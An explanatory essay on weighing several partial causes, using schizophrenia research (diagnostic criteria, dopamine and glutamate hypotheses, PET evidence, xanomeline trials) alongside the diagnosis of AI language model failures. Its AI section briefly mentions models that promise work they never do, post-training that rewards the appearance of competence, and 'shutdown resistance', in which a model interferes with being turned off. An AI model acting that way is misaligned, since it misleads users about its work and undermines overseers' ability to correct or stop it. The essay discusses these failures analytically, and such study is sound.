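# Weighing several partial causes: schizophrenia research and the diagnosis of AI failures

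## What it means to name the cause of a syndrome or a failure

Schizophrenia is a severe mental disorder in which people may hear voices, hold false beliefs that evidence doesn't change, lose motivation and struggle to think clearly. *Learning DSM-5 by Case Example* (Skodol et al., 2017) gives its prevalence as 0.3% to 0.7% of the population, with psychosis typically emerging between the late teens and the early thirties. Nobody has found a single cause. Researchers have proposed explanations centred on the brain chemicals dopamine and glutamate, the nerve cells that inhibit other nerve cells, the immune system and gut bacteria, and each explanation fits some of the evidence.

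People who build and study AI language models, the programs behind chatbots, have a similar problem. They name many failures after what a user or tester saw, then find several overlapping candidate causes. Missing evidence is part of the problem in both fields, but so is the question itself, because "the cause" can mean several things and some ways of asking for it have no good answer.

### Diagnosis by symptoms

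Psychiatrists diagnose schizophrenia with one of two manuals. DSM-5, from the American Psychiatric Association, lists five characteristic symptoms: delusions, hallucinations, disorganised speech, grossly disorganised or catatonic behaviour, and negative symptoms such as a loss of motivation. According to First and colleagues, a patient must show at least two of the five during the same month, including at least one of the first three. The disturbance must last six months and seriously impair work, study or relationships. The clinician must also rule out drug use, mood disorders and medical conditions such as a brain tumour.

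The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, lists seven symptoms and requires two, including at least one from a core group of four. The symptoms need to last only one month. According to *Schizophrenia and catatonia* (Nickl-Jockschat, Steiner and colleagues, 2025), the ICD-11 group considered requiring six months but kept one because no evidence favoured either figure. Someone who has been ill for three months can therefore have schizophrenia under one manual but not the other, even though their brain is the same.

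Clinicians usually sort the symptoms of schizophrenia into three groups. Positive symptoms are additions to or distortions of normal experience, chiefly hallucinations and delusions. Negative symptoms are losses of motivation and expression. Cognitive symptoms are problems of memory and attention; DSM-5 does not count them towards the diagnosis, though they do much of the harm to patients' working lives. *What is schizophrenia* (Striebel, 2024), a review of the symptoms, reports that up to 80% of patients have auditory hallucinations at some time, and that almost 60% of those with chronic illness have at least one negative symptom. In one sample, about a quarter of patients had only mild cognitive impairments and 44% had severe ones. Antipsychotic drugs, which act mainly by blocking dopamine, help with positive symptoms far more than with negative ones.

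Patients with very different symptoms can meet the DSM-5 rule. Of the 26 possible combinations of two or more of the five symptoms, 25 qualify. One patient may have delusions and hallucinations and another disorganised speech and negative symptoms, so that they share no symptom on the list. Striebel describes two patients who differ nearly as much. Marta, 65, believes that she is a psychiatrist and that the CIA controls her mind. She refuses treatment and has a record of arrests. DeShawn, 23, had his first psychotic break at 19 and has attempted suicide twice. He has returned to college, but he stays in his room and seldom talks to his parents.

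Such variety is common in psychiatry. *Heterogeneity in psychiatric diagnostic classification* (Allsopp, Read and colleagues, 2019) cites a count by Olbert and colleagues in which 58.3% of DSM-5 diagnoses allow two people to qualify without sharing a symptom. It also quotes the psychologist Bannister, who in 1968 called schizophrenia "a semantic Titanic" and held that such either-or categories are too primitive for science. That seems too harsh as a description of actual patients. If most of them hear voices at some point, most pairs will share a symptom, and a pair with none in common won't be typical, though the rule allows it. But the criticism does apply to anyone who assumes that one diagnosis must mean one mechanism.

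A syndrome is a set of symptoms that tend to occur together and that doctors name before they know the cause. Smallpox, by contrast, was a clear-cut disease caused by a single virus, and *Causal models in epidemiology* points out that nobody developed the disease without it. *Evolving Concepts of the Schizophrenia Spectrum* (Cuthbert and Morris, 2021) describes the links between diagnostic categories and biological measures as modest and inconsistent, and favours the view that the label "schizophrenia" covers a broad syndrome. *Schizophrenia* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still lists the lack of a biological marker that clinicians could act on among the main obstacles to better treatment.

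### How developers make a language model, and where a failure can start

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Developers first train the network on vast amounts of text. It predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the model learns patterns this way that no programmer wrote down. Developers then use post-training to shape how the model behaves as an assistant or agent, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. After that, the weights usually stay fixed. The company that deploys the model adds standing instructions (the system prompt), the user adds a request, and software may connect the model to tools such as a search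 engine. Many models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act.

A failure can start at any of these stages. The training text may contain a falsehood, post-training may have rewarded confident guesses, the system prompt may forbid the answer "I don't know", or the search tool may return an outdated page. Any of the four can produce the same false sentence, which is usually called a hallucination. The word comes from psychiatry, where it describes a kind of perception, but here it means that a model stated something false as if it were true.

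*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), a physician and AI researcher's proposal for writing up AI failures as clinical case reports, uses this example. Two models both hallucinate, one because of errors in its training data and the other because its system prompt tells it to answer regardless of its confidence. Fixing either cause would do little for the other model. Jeong also describes the reverse, in which one model never asks clarifying questions, another follows its system prompt so rigidly that the results get worse, and a third promises work that it never does. These seemingly separate faults may share one cause, post-training that rewarded the appearance of competence.

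"Shutdown resistance" is the same kind of name. It describes a model interfering with an attempt to turn it off, but not whether the model was pursuing a goal of its own or had misread its instructions.

Jeong proposes classifying failures by mechanism instead of by symptom, and the companion paper, *Model Medicine* (2026), sketches a taxonomy modeled on the psychiatric manuals. Failures can't be classified this way until their mechanisms are found, and psychiatrists have kept symptom-based categories for over a century for much the same reason. Jeong presents the categories as a working hypothesis. Of the 20 cases in *M-CARE*, one rests on a controlled experiment, and no outside group has replicated any of them.

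### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

A necessary cause is one without which the outcome cannot occur, and a sufficient cause is one that always brings it about. Most of what people call causes are neither. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) explains what they are.

Mackie's example is a house fire that experts blame on an electrical short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, since the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler overhead. But the short-circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were together sufficient, and the other two would not have been enough without the short-circuit. Mackie calls the short-circuit an *inus* condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is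 itself unnecessary but sufficient. A is an inus condition of P if, for some X and some Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. In the example, P is the fire, A is the short-circuit, X is the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler, and Y covers every other way for the house to catch fire.

On this account, the experts' verdict normally means that the short-circuit is a factor of the right kind, that it occurred, that the rest of X was in place, and that no rival route in Y was complete at the time. Anyone who disputes the verdict has to dispute one of these claims. The last is the easiest to forget. An investigator who stops looking after finding a short-circuit has not checked whether the stove could have started the fire.

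Mackie adds that a causal question is incomplete until we specify the causal field, his term for the range of cases being compared. The virus is a good answer to "What causes influenza?" if we are comparing people who catch influenza with people who do not. But if everyone being compared was exposed to the virus, it does not explain why only some of them fell ill.

Epidemiologists use a closely related model. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the disease. They draw each set as a pie whose slices are called component causes. A disease usually has several possible pies, and a factor may be a slice in some but not others. A slice can more plainly be called a "contributing cause", a factor that helps to produce an outcome but need not produce it alone. Removing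 any slice prevents every case that depended on that pie, so a doctor can prevent disease without knowing the other slices. How strong a cause looks in a population depends on how common the other slices in its pies are, which can vary from place to place even when the biology is the same.

Rothman and Greenland illustrate the point with yellow shanks, a trait that certain fowl develop when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the diet causes it. Both farmers observed correctly, but the trait requires both the genes and the corn. Engineers can make the same mistake. A team that runs several models on one system prompt will tend to blame the training of whichever model fails.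 If the team runs one model on several prompts instead, it will tend to blame the prompt.

### Why the shares can add up to 200 percent

Suppose a failure or a disease has occurred 100 times. Sixty of the cases required both factor A and factor B, and the other 40 required both A and C. In no case would anything else have produced the same outcome.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cases that need A and B | 60 | 60 | 0 |
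| 40 cases that need A and C | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Cases that removing the factor prevents | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Removing A prevents all 100 cases, removing B prevents 60 and removing C prevents 40. These shares correctly add up to 200%, because each case needed two factors and is counted once for each. If every case had needed five factors, the total would have been 500%. *The causal pie model* gives that figure for a household lamp, which needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source.

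If "What percentage is due to B?" means "how many cases would removing B prevent?", the answer is therefore 60%. This does not leave a remainder for A and C to divide, as people often want. Splitting each case equally between its two factors makes the shares total 100%, with 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. That is a convention for sharing out blame and a poor guide to repair, because removing A would prevent all 100 cases, not 50. The cases themselves can be divided cleanly, with 60% produced by A with B and 40% by A with C.

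Real mixtures of causes are less tidy. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine 1,000 people who smoke and work with asbestos, of whom 35 develop lung cancer. One of the 35 would have developed it anyway, nine because of smoking alone, four because of asbestos alone, and 21 only because of both. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases, or 86%. Removing asbestos would prevent 25, or 71% (the paper prints 61%, a division error). The two shares again add up to more than 100%. The excess is 20 cases, because the 21 joint cases count toward both shares and the one case that would have occurred anyway counts toward neither.

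In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work cause as much as 40% of cancers. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most cancers. Rothman and Greenland reject this reply because workplace exposure and smoking can both contribute to the same cancer, so the shares of different causes can add up to more than 100%. The 40% figure may still have been too high, but subtracting the shares of other causes could not show that. For the same reason, the heritability of 60% to 80% that Gong and colleagues report for schizophrenia does not limit the environment's share to the remaining 20% to 40%.

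### Four ways for causes to combine

Different causes may lead to the same late step, called the final common pathway, which produces the symptoms. Blocking that step helps every patient, whatever started the process, so a drug that works there is only weak evidence about the original cause.

A label may also cover several diseases with different mechanisms but similar symptoms. Group averages are then misleading. If a chemical is markedly raised in a fifth of patients and normal in the rest, the group average rises by only a fifth as much, so a large abnormality in some patients looks like a small one in all of them. *Network Analysis-Based Disentanglement of the Symptom Heterogeneity in Asian Patients with Schizophrenia* describes both possibilities for schizophrenia, as the "single common pathway" and the "many schizophrenias", along with an intermediate view in which one illness involves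 several disease processes at once.

Causes can interact within a single case, as A and B do in the invented example, even if they act at different times. Rothman and Greenland describe a person whose head injury permanently upsets their balance and who, many years later, falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice belong to the same pie, and the hip would not have broken if either had been absent.

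Finally, separate causes may coincide. Two faults, each with a complete mechanism, are present in the same week or the same patient, and observers take them for one. If each is enough for the outcome, removing only one changes nothing, so a test that removes one factor and shows no change does not rule that factor out as a cause. The shares that added up to 200% above add up to zero here. Mackie gives an example from cricket. A wicket-keeper who is also a good batsman gets hurt during a match. He cannot bat, and his substitute drops a catch that the injured player would have taken. Either setback was enough to lose the match, so preventing only one would not have saved it, but his injury, which caused both, cost the team the game.

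It can be impossible to distinguish these arrangements using group figures alone. Pearce and Greenland show this with two people and two exposures. In one version, either exposure is enough to make the first person ill, but the second falls ill only after both. In the other, the first person responds only to one exposure and the second only to the other, and the exposures do not interact. In both versions, half the group falls ill under either exposure alone and everyone does under both. To tell the versions apart, an investigator would have to see how the same person responds to each exposure in turn.

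## Dopamine: a strong explanation of some symptoms

Dopamine is a chemical that some nerve cells release to signal to others. It works by attaching to proteins on the receiving cell, called receptors. Until 2024, every drug approved for schizophrenia acted mainly by blocking one type of receptor, called D2. Researchers have linked dopamine to schizophrenia since the 1960s, and they have revised "the dopamine hypothesis" twice since then, each time because of findings that did not fit.

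### From too much dopamine to a final common pathway

Antipsychotic drugs came before the dopamine theory of schizophrenia. Tsou, in *Intervention, Causal Reasoning, and the Neurobiology of Mental Disorders*, describes how the French surgeon Henri Laborit tried chlorpromazine in 1951 to prevent surgical shock and noticed that it left patients sleepy and uninterested in their surroundings. Two Paris psychiatrists gave it to psychotic patients the next year with striking results. In 1963 Carlsson and Lindqvist found that drugs of this kind speed up the turnover of dopamine in mice. In the 1970s several groups showed that the more strongly a drug bound to dopamine receptors, the more potent it was as an antipsychotic. Evidence from amphetamine, which makes nerve cells release dopamine, also supported the theory. Large doses can produce delusions and hallucinations in people without schizophrenia,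 and antipsychotics relieve these symptoms.

Howes and Kapur (2009), in *The Dopamine Hypothesis of Schizophrenia*, call the theory that came out of this work version I. In version I, schizophrenia results from too much dopamine signalling, with no distinction between brain regions or kinds of symptom. If the whole system were overactive, patients should have more of dopamine's breakdown products in their spinal fluid, but many did not, and some had less than healthy people. Clozapine, which binds rather weakly to D2 receptors, helped patients whom stronger blockers had failed to help. Counts of D2 receptors were also inconclusive, because early scans of untreated patients gave conflicting results and drug treatment before death could explain the differences researchers found in brains after death.

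In response, Davis and colleagues proposed version II in 1991. It held that a shortage of dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain that supports planning and working memory, leads to an excess in the striatum, a deeper structure involved in movement and motivation. The shortage would explain negative symptoms and the excess positive ones. Scans had shown low blood flow in patients' frontal cortex, which correlated with low levels of dopamine's breakdown products. Animal experiments provided causal evidence. Destroying dopamine neurons in the prefrontal cortex raised dopamine in the striatum, and applying dopamine-like drugs to the prefrontal cortex lowered levels of dopamine's breakdown products in the striatum.

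But nobody had measured the frontal shortage directly in patients, and by 2009 there was little clear evidence for it. Three studies had measured D1 receptors, the main dopamine receptors in the prefrontal cortex, in unmedicated patients. One found fewer than in healthy people, one found no difference and one found more. Version II also did not account for the many risk factors researchers had identified by then. Migration multiplies the risk of schizophrenia by about 2.9, and complications of pregnancy or birth and frequent cannabis use each roughly double it.

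Howes and Kapur therefore proposed version III, in which genes, stress, drugs and early injuries, in various combinations, lead the nerve cells that supply the striatum to make and release too much dopamine. In this account, the excess is the final common pathway to psychosis, meaning hallucinations and delusions. They cite animal experiments in which social isolation or stress before birth made the same system overactive. This version moves the fault from the receptors to the cells that send the signal. Negative and cognitive symptoms come from changes in several other systems as well, often before the first psychotic episode. Howes and Kapur say their theory is more accurately a hypothesis of "psychosis-in-schizophrenia" than of schizophrenia.

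### How dopamine might produce a delusion

*Psychosis as a State of Aberrant Salience* (2003), by Shitij Kapur, proposes how excess dopamine could lead someone to believe that the police are following them, which the excess alone does not explain. Normally, dopamine neurons respond to things that matter, such as a sign of food or danger, and the dopamine makes those things grab attention and drive action. Kapur calls this quality salience. He suggests that before a psychotic episode, the neurons begin to release dopamine at moments unconnected with events. Whatever the person is seeing or thinking then feels important for no reason. One patient recalled being "fascinated by the little insignificant things around me".

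This state can last from days to years. The person looks for an explanation, and the delusion is the one they arrive at. It brings relief, and they start to find support for it in strangers' glances and newspaper headlines. Because people draw their explanations from what they already know and fear, the same chemical fault can lead to different beliefs. Kapur imagines a patient in Africa who blames a shaman and one in Toronto who blames the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Hallucinations arise more directly, when memories and mental images acquire the same false importance.

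The theory fits several facts about treatment and relapse. Patients on antipsychotics often say that a voice or an idea "doesn't bother me as much", but they still believe in it, sometimes for years. In Kapur's account, the drug makes the idea draw less attention, but the patient still has to work to give up the belief. If patients stop the drug, the abnormal dopamine release returns and often brings back the old delusions. A single dose of amphetamine can also briefly bring back a former patient's own symptoms, though it does not make most healthy people psychotic.

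Much of the evidence for the early stages is weak, however. Patients usually see a doctor only after psychosis has begun, so Kapur had to rely largely on anecdotes and patients' memories. Howes and Kapur suggest extending the idea to negative symptoms, since a constant background of dopamine release might drown out the signals of real rewards and reduce motivation. They say this still needs testing in patients.

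### What the scans show

Researchers cannot measure dopamine directly in a living human brain, so they estimate it with positron emission tomography (PET). They inject a weakly radioactive substance, called a tracer, and a scanner records where it collects. To study how much dopamine nerve cells can make, the tracer they use is a radioactively labeled form of L-dopa, the chemical precursor that nerve endings in the striatum convert to dopamine and store.

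Howes and Kapur counted nine such studies of patients with schizophrenia. Seven found raised synthesis in the striatum, with effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations) from 0.63 to 1.89. Of the other two, both of chronic patients, one found a small increase that could easily be due to chance and the other found a small decrease. Every study of patients who were acutely psychotic during the scan found an increase. In other experiments, researchers used a drug to force dopamine out of nerve endings and measured how much of a tracer it displaced from receptors. It displaced about twice as much in patients as in healthy people.

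Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving the heterogeneity of dopamine subsystems dysfunction in schizophrenia*, pooled the PET studies they could find up to January 2025. Their analysis covers 692 patients and 730 controls across all dopamine measures. Fourteen of the studies, with 179 patients and 194 controls, measured dopamine synthesis.

| Patients compared with healthy controls | Effect size for dopamine synthesis in the striatum | 95% confidence interval |
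|---|---|---|
| Never medicated | 0.74 | 0.40 to 1.07 |
| Off medication, including never medicated | 0.38 | 0.06 to 0.69 |
| On medication | 0.06 | −0.49 to 0.60 |
| All patients | 0.21 | −0.11 to 0.53 |

If the values follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.38 means that about 65% of patients are above the average healthy person, compared with 50% if there were no difference. An effect size of 0.74 means that about 77% are. Many patients therefore have ordinary values, and no doctor could diagnose schizophrenia from such a scan. The estimates are lower than the range of 0.63 to 1.89 might suggest, partly because that range covers only the seven studies with clearly positive results. The estimate for never-medicated patients, which is the best test of the illness itself, is based on 45 people.

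Medication is a confounder, a factor that can imitate or hide the effect under study. Antipsychotics block receptors on the receiving cell and also those that dopamine neurons use to sense their own output, and the neurons may respond by making more dopamine. Howes and Kapur cite evidence of such a rise in healthy volunteers after short treatment. Successful longer treatment can lower synthesis in patients, yet some still have raised levels after many years on the drugs. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which older antipsychotics increased synthesis over the long term and newer ones changed it little. A scan of a medicated patient therefore reflects both the illness and the treatment, and the contribution of each differs between studies.

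The estimate of 0.06 is therefore poor evidence that dopamine synthesis is normal in treated patients, since its interval includes both a sizeable deficit and a sizeable excess. It also doesn't show that the drugs lowered synthesis, because the medicated and unmedicated patients were mostly different people. Based on the published intervals, the gap between 0.38 and 0.06 is about as large as its own standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The gap between never-medicated and medicated patients is about twice its standard error, which is stronger but still modest evidence of a difference.

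The choice of tracer and the year of publication matter mainly for a different measurement, the availability of D2 receptors and the closely related D3 receptors. Zhao and colleagues found an average effect size of 1.52 in the striatum with an early tracer called NMSP, against 0.16 and 0.18 with two later ones, neither clearly different from zero. The estimated effect also fell by 0.05 for each later year of publication, or half a standard deviation per decade. The effects of tracer and year are hard to separate because all the NMSP studies appeared between 1986 and 1997, so a change of tracer would look like a decline over time even if nothing else had changed. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect of publication year on estimates of dopamine synthesis. The smaller estimates in later receptor studies therefore weaken the old claim about excess receptors much more than they weaken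 version III, which had already put the receptor increase at 10% to 20% at most.

The evidence for the frontal half of version II is still weak. In the prefrontal cortex, Zhao and colleagues found no consistent difference in D1 receptors and no significant difference in dopamine synthesis, though the synthesis data covered only 49 patients and could have missed a modest shortage. They found markedly lower D2/3 availability in the thalamus and other regions outside the striatum, but only in medicated patients and from just two studies. They suggest that antipsychotics may have produced the shortage that some researchers ascribed to the illness. A simpler explanation is that the drugs were occupying receptors to which the tracer would otherwise have attached. Under either explanation, the lower availability gives little support to version II.

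Evidence from people not diagnosed with schizophrenia strengthens the link between dopamine and psychosis. Howes and Kapur report that dopamine synthesis is raised in relatives of patients and in people with early warning signs, whose levels approach those of patients. The increase is therefore unlikely to be only a late result of long illness and treatment. They also report that synthesis is not raised in mania or depression without psychosis, but is raised in psychosis in at least one other disorder. This is what one would expect if dopamine contributes to hallucinations and delusions whatever the diagnosis.

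### Why a drug that works does not identify the cause

The success of D2 blockers made the dopamine hypothesis popular, and many people have taken that success as proof of it. Kapur divides the hypothesis into two claims: antipsychotics work by blocking dopamine, and psychosis involves abnormal dopamine. Strong evidence for the first claim does not prove the second.

Tsou makes the best case for learning about causes from drugs. He uses the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which A is a cause of B if changing A by an intervention changes B. Positive symptoms subside when antipsychotics reduce dopamine signalling and appear when stimulants increase it, which is good evidence that dopamine can influence psychosis. But as Tsou accepts, effective treatment does not prove that a disorder has a particular cause. Kapur describes a 1956 experiment in which rats that had learned to associate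 a bell with an electric shock tried to escape when they heard the bell. After an antipsychotic they ignored the bell, though they could still move and still reacted to the shock. Since the drug made the warning matter less to rats with normal dopamine, it may also make a delusion matter less to a patient whose dopamine is normal.

Another problem for the dopamine explanation is that the drugs do not help some patients. PET can show what share of a patient's D2 receptors a drug occupies. Howes and Kapur report that conventional treatment needs a certain level of blockade to work, but that some patients improve little even when blockade is high. Some of these patients may have no dopamine excess to begin with. If a patient still hears voices when a drug is blocking most of the receptors, excess signalling through those receptors is very unlikely to be the only cause.

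In 1988 a trial showed that clozapine worked better than chlorpromazine in patients who had not responded to other treatment, even though it binds more weakly to D2 receptors. Clozapine also acts on serotonin receptors and other dopamine receptors, any of which might explain the extra benefit. But it does block D2 receptors to some extent, and for decades every drug approved for schizophrenia blocked them at least partly.

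### Xanomeline-trospium

The exception, xanomeline, began as a treatment for dementia. It activates receptors for another chemical messenger, acetylcholine, chiefly the muscarinic types M1 and M4. *Targeting muscarinic receptors for treating schizophrenia* (Paul and Yohn, 2026) describes how Eli Lilly tested it in 343 patients with Alzheimer's disease. Cognition improved modestly, and about half the patients on the highest dose dropped out because of side effects such as nausea. But delusions and hallucinations unexpectedly improved within two to three weeks. A small trial in 20 people with schizophrenia was also encouraging. Karuna Therapeutics later added trospium, which reduces the side effects by blocking muscarinic receptors outside the brain. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the combination in September 2024.

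The approval followed three five-week trials against placebo in hospital patients with acute psychosis. *Efficacy and Safety of Xanomeline-Trospium Chloride in Schizophrenia* (Kaul, Sawchak and colleagues, 2024) reports the last of them, which randomised 256 people and measured symptoms on a scale from 30 to 210 points. Scores fell by 20.6 points with the drug and 12.2 with placebo, a difference of 8.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 12.4) and an effect size of 0.60. Effects in the other two trials were similar or slightly larger. Karuna sponsored the trial, which excluded patients with a history of treatment resistance, and Paul co-wrote the paper. The review *Xanomeline–Trospium Validates Muscarinic Agonism as an Effective Non-Dopaminergic Treatment for Schizophrenia* notes that no published trial has compared the drug directly with another antipsychotic.

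In 2009 Howes and Kapur still held that D2 receptors were necessary for antipsychotic treatment. These results refute that claim, because xanomeline works without blocking those receptors. It is less certain that the treatment is "non-dopaminergic", as that review's title calls it. Defenders of the dopamine hypothesis can reply that xanomeline lowers dopamine release earlier in the causal chain, so less dopamine reaches the receptors that other drugs block.

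Paul and Yohn describe two ways xanomeline could lower dopamine activity. Activating M4 receptors reduces the release of acetylcholine onto dopamine neurons, both where they originate in the midbrain and where they end in the striatum, so the neurons receive less stimulation. Activating M1 receptors excites inhibitory cells in the frontal cortex, which then reduce the cortical signals that drive dopamine neurons. According to the review *Beyond dopamine*, xanomeline does reduce dopamine neurons' activity and dopamine release in animals.

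In *Increasing dopamine synthesis capacity in the dorsal striatum and tonic acetylcholine*, Eyles, Du and colleagues (2026) raised the levels of two dopamine-making enzymes in part of the striatum in rats. The resting level of dopamine didn't change, but that of acetylcholine doubled. Acetylcholine normally helps to limit bursts of dopamine release, and the team suspects that a constant excess makes dopamine nerve endings insensitive to this limit. Xanomeline might restore the limit by lowering acetylcholine. Eyles and colleagues call applying this to patients speculative. Nobody knows whether acetylcholine is raised in patients, and no one has measured xanomeline's effect on both chemicals in the same animal model.

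The ARISE trial offers a rough test of whether xanomeline and D2 blockers share a pathway. If xanomeline relieves psychosis by an entirely separate route, it should help when doctors add it to a D2 blocker. If both drugs act on dopamine signalling, adding it should help less. *Safety and Efficacy of Adjunctive Xanomeline and Trospium Chloride* (2025), a conference abstract from the trial's sponsor, Bristol Myers Squibb, describes 396 patients who still had symptoms on a stable dose of an antipsychotic. After six weeks, symptom scores had fallen by 14.3 points with xanomeline-trospium added and by 12.2 with placebo added, a difference of 2.0 points that was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

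In an analysis the investigators ran only after seeing the result, patients taking antipsychotics other than risperidone improved by 3.4 points more than those on placebo, while patients on risperidone showed no meaningful benefit. Paul and Yohn suggest that risperidone's strong dopamine blockade had left little room for improvement, which fits a shared pathway. But the trial may have failed for other reasons. All these patients had already responded poorly to at least one drug, and the psychiatrist Husseini Manji, whom Kuntz (2025) quotes in *Cobenfy as Add-On Treatment for Schizophrenia Fails to Meet Primary Endpoint*, points out that an added benefit is harder to demonstrate in patients already on treatment. The confidence interval also allows for a benefit of up to 4.5 points. ARISE is compatible with the dopamine reply but does little to confirm it.

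### Progress or protection from refutation

In 2011, the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler and the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner asked whether the dopamine hypothesis was getting closer to the truth as it changed, or whether its supporters were changing it to rescue it each time it failed. They were more interested in how researchers had judged the hypothesis over the years than in whether it was true, but they still concluded that the evidence was too weak to keep it as it stood. They also wanted to know why the field had been so slow to reject it after decades of extensive testing.

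Kendler and Schaffner held that there was no direct evidence for the dopamine hypothesis. Carol Tamminga, a schizophrenia researcher who later helped design the third xanomeline-trospium trial, replied that their review was exhaustive and that they had set a high bar for verifying a hypothesis. Much of the dispute is about how high that bar should be. Tsou argues that a hypothesis can earn support when several partly independent kinds of evidence agree, and he counts drug effects, stimulant psychosis and brain imaging among them.

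Tsou's standard seems the more reasonable one for a brain disorder that no one can reproduce in full in an animal, but it has to apply to each claim separately. Several kinds of evidence support the claim that excess dopamine in the striatum contributes to psychosis, and the scans of never-medicated patients do not depend on whether any drug works. Tsou also defends the claim that a shortage of dopamine in the frontal cortex causes negative symptoms, but the evidence for this is much less consistent. His evidence is largely animal experiments, drug effects and poor performance on frontal tasks, while direct measurements in patients have not shown the shortage.

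The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a revision of a theory progressive if it correctly predicts something new, and degenerating if it only accommodates what has already gone wrong. Version II does poorly by this test. It explained the mixed spinal-fluid results, but researchers looked for the frontal shortage, its boldest new claim, and did not reliably find it.

Version III does better, although it explains less. It largely leaves the negative and cognitive symptoms, which cause much of the disability in schizophrenia, to other explanations. That was a retreat, but it made the remaining claim easier to test. Howes and Kapur predicted that people who met the criteria for schizophrenia without being psychotic would not show the dopamine excess. They also called for drugs that act on dopamine production and release, directly or from upstream. Xanomeline may be such a drug, but the theory did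 not lead to the discovery of its effect on psychosis, which happened by accident before version III existed.

Dopamine neurons receive signals from so many other systems that a defender of the theory could find some "upstream" route from almost any effective drug to dopamine. If finding such a route is enough to count every new antipsychotic as support, no drug can count against the theory. Howes and Kapur, however, wrote that version III would fail if a drug relieved psychosis while the dopamine abnormality continued unimpeded, and gave a drug that acts on glutamate receptors as a possible example. Researchers could run the same test on xanomeline by scanning unmedicated patients before treatment and again after their symptoms had improved. If dopamine synthesis and release were still as high as before, the reply that xanomeline acts upstream of dopamine would be wrong, and so would the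 claim that dopamine is the final common pathway.

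## Glutamate and inhibitory neurons: an explanation further upstream

Version III of the dopamine hypothesis does not explain why dopamine neurons become overactive, and it explains little of the negative and cognitive symptoms. Many researchers look for both explanations in glutamate, the brain's main excitatory messenger, which makes the cell that receives it more likely to fire. In the usual glutamate account, one kind of glutamate receptor, the NMDA receptor, works too weakly in people with schizophrenia. This weakness would be upstream of dopamine, meaning earlier in the causal chain, and some of its effects might not involve dopamine at all.

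### The NMDA receptor and the drugs that block it

The NMDA receptor is a channel in the cell's outer membrane, made of four protein subunits. Harrison and Bannerman (2023) explain in *GRIN2A (NR2A)* that two are always of a type called NR1 and the other two usually belong to a family called NR2. Glutamate attaches to the NR2 subunits, and the channel also needs glycine or D-serine to attach to NR1. Even then, it stays blocked until other signals have excited the cell. When it opens, calcium flows in and can strengthen the connection with the cell that released the glutamate, which is one way the brain forms memories.

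Phencyclidine (PCP) and ketamine lodge inside the open channel and block it. Doctors tried PCP as an anaesthetic in the 1950s but gave it up because some patients woke agitated, confused or psychotic. Doctors still use ketamine, a shorter-acting relative.

In 1994 the psychiatrist John Krystal and colleagues published the best-known experiment with ketamine in healthy people. On three separate days, nineteen volunteers received a 40-minute infusion of placebo, a low dose of ketamine (0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight) or a higher dose (0.5 mg), without knowing which. Ketamine changed their perception and produced behaviour resembling both the positive and the negative symptoms of schizophrenia. The volunteers also did worse on tests of sustained attention and verbal fluency, and on a card-sorting task in which people must notice that the rule has changed. They could repeat words immediately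 but recalled fewer after a delay. A brief test for general confusion showed no significant effect, so the volunteers were not simply too drugged to follow instructions.

Much of the early dopamine theory was based on amphetamine, which mainly mimics the positive symptoms. A drug that mimicked all three groups of symptoms suggested that one fault might explain the whole syndrome.

But the experiment has limits as a model of the illness. Someone who feels detached from their body can guess that they have not received placebo, and what looks like emotional withdrawal may be intoxication. Ketamine also blocks receptors for an hour or so throughout an adult brain that developed normally, whereas schizophrenia usually takes years to emerge. The results show that blocking NMDA receptors can cause such symptoms, as does an autoimmune illness in which antibodies attack the receptor, but they do not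 establish that patients with schizophrenia have weak NMDA receptors.

### From a weak receptor to excess dopamine

Interneurons are the usual explanation for how blocking an excitatory receptor could make part of the brain more active. These cells act on their neighbours, mostly by releasing an inhibitory messenger called GABA. Some interneurons contain a protein called parvalbumin and connect around the bodies of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells that carry signals out of the cortex. This gives them strong control over when the pyramidal cells fire.

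According to the circuit account, the NMDA receptors on parvalbumin cells are too weak, so these cells receive less excitation and release less GABA. The pyramidal cells then fire too much or at the wrong times. Normally, groups of pyramidal cells fire together in fast gamma rhythms, which parvalbumin cells help to pace. Disturbed rhythms in the prefrontal cortex could impair working memory without any change in dopamine.

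*Emerging Neurobiological and Therapeutic Insights into Schizophrenia* (Oatu, Capatina and colleagues, 2026) describes a path from the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, to the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. Overactive cells in the hippocampus excite the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. The nucleus accumbens inhibits the ventral pallidum, which normally restrains the dopamine neurons. With less restraint, these neurons fire more and release more dopamine in the striatum.

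The evidence for each step comes from different places.

| Step in the circuit account | Where the main evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| NMDA signalling is weak | Patients, but only a few with damaging gene variants; healthy volunteers given ketamine |
| The weakness affects parvalbumin cells | Mice |
| Parvalbumin cells inhibit less | Post-mortem tissue, indirectly, from lower levels of GAD67 and parvalbumin |
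| Pyramidal cells fire too much or at the wrong times | Patients, for altered gamma rhythms; animals, for overactivity caused by lost inhibition |
| The hippocampus drives dopamine neurons through this path | Animals |
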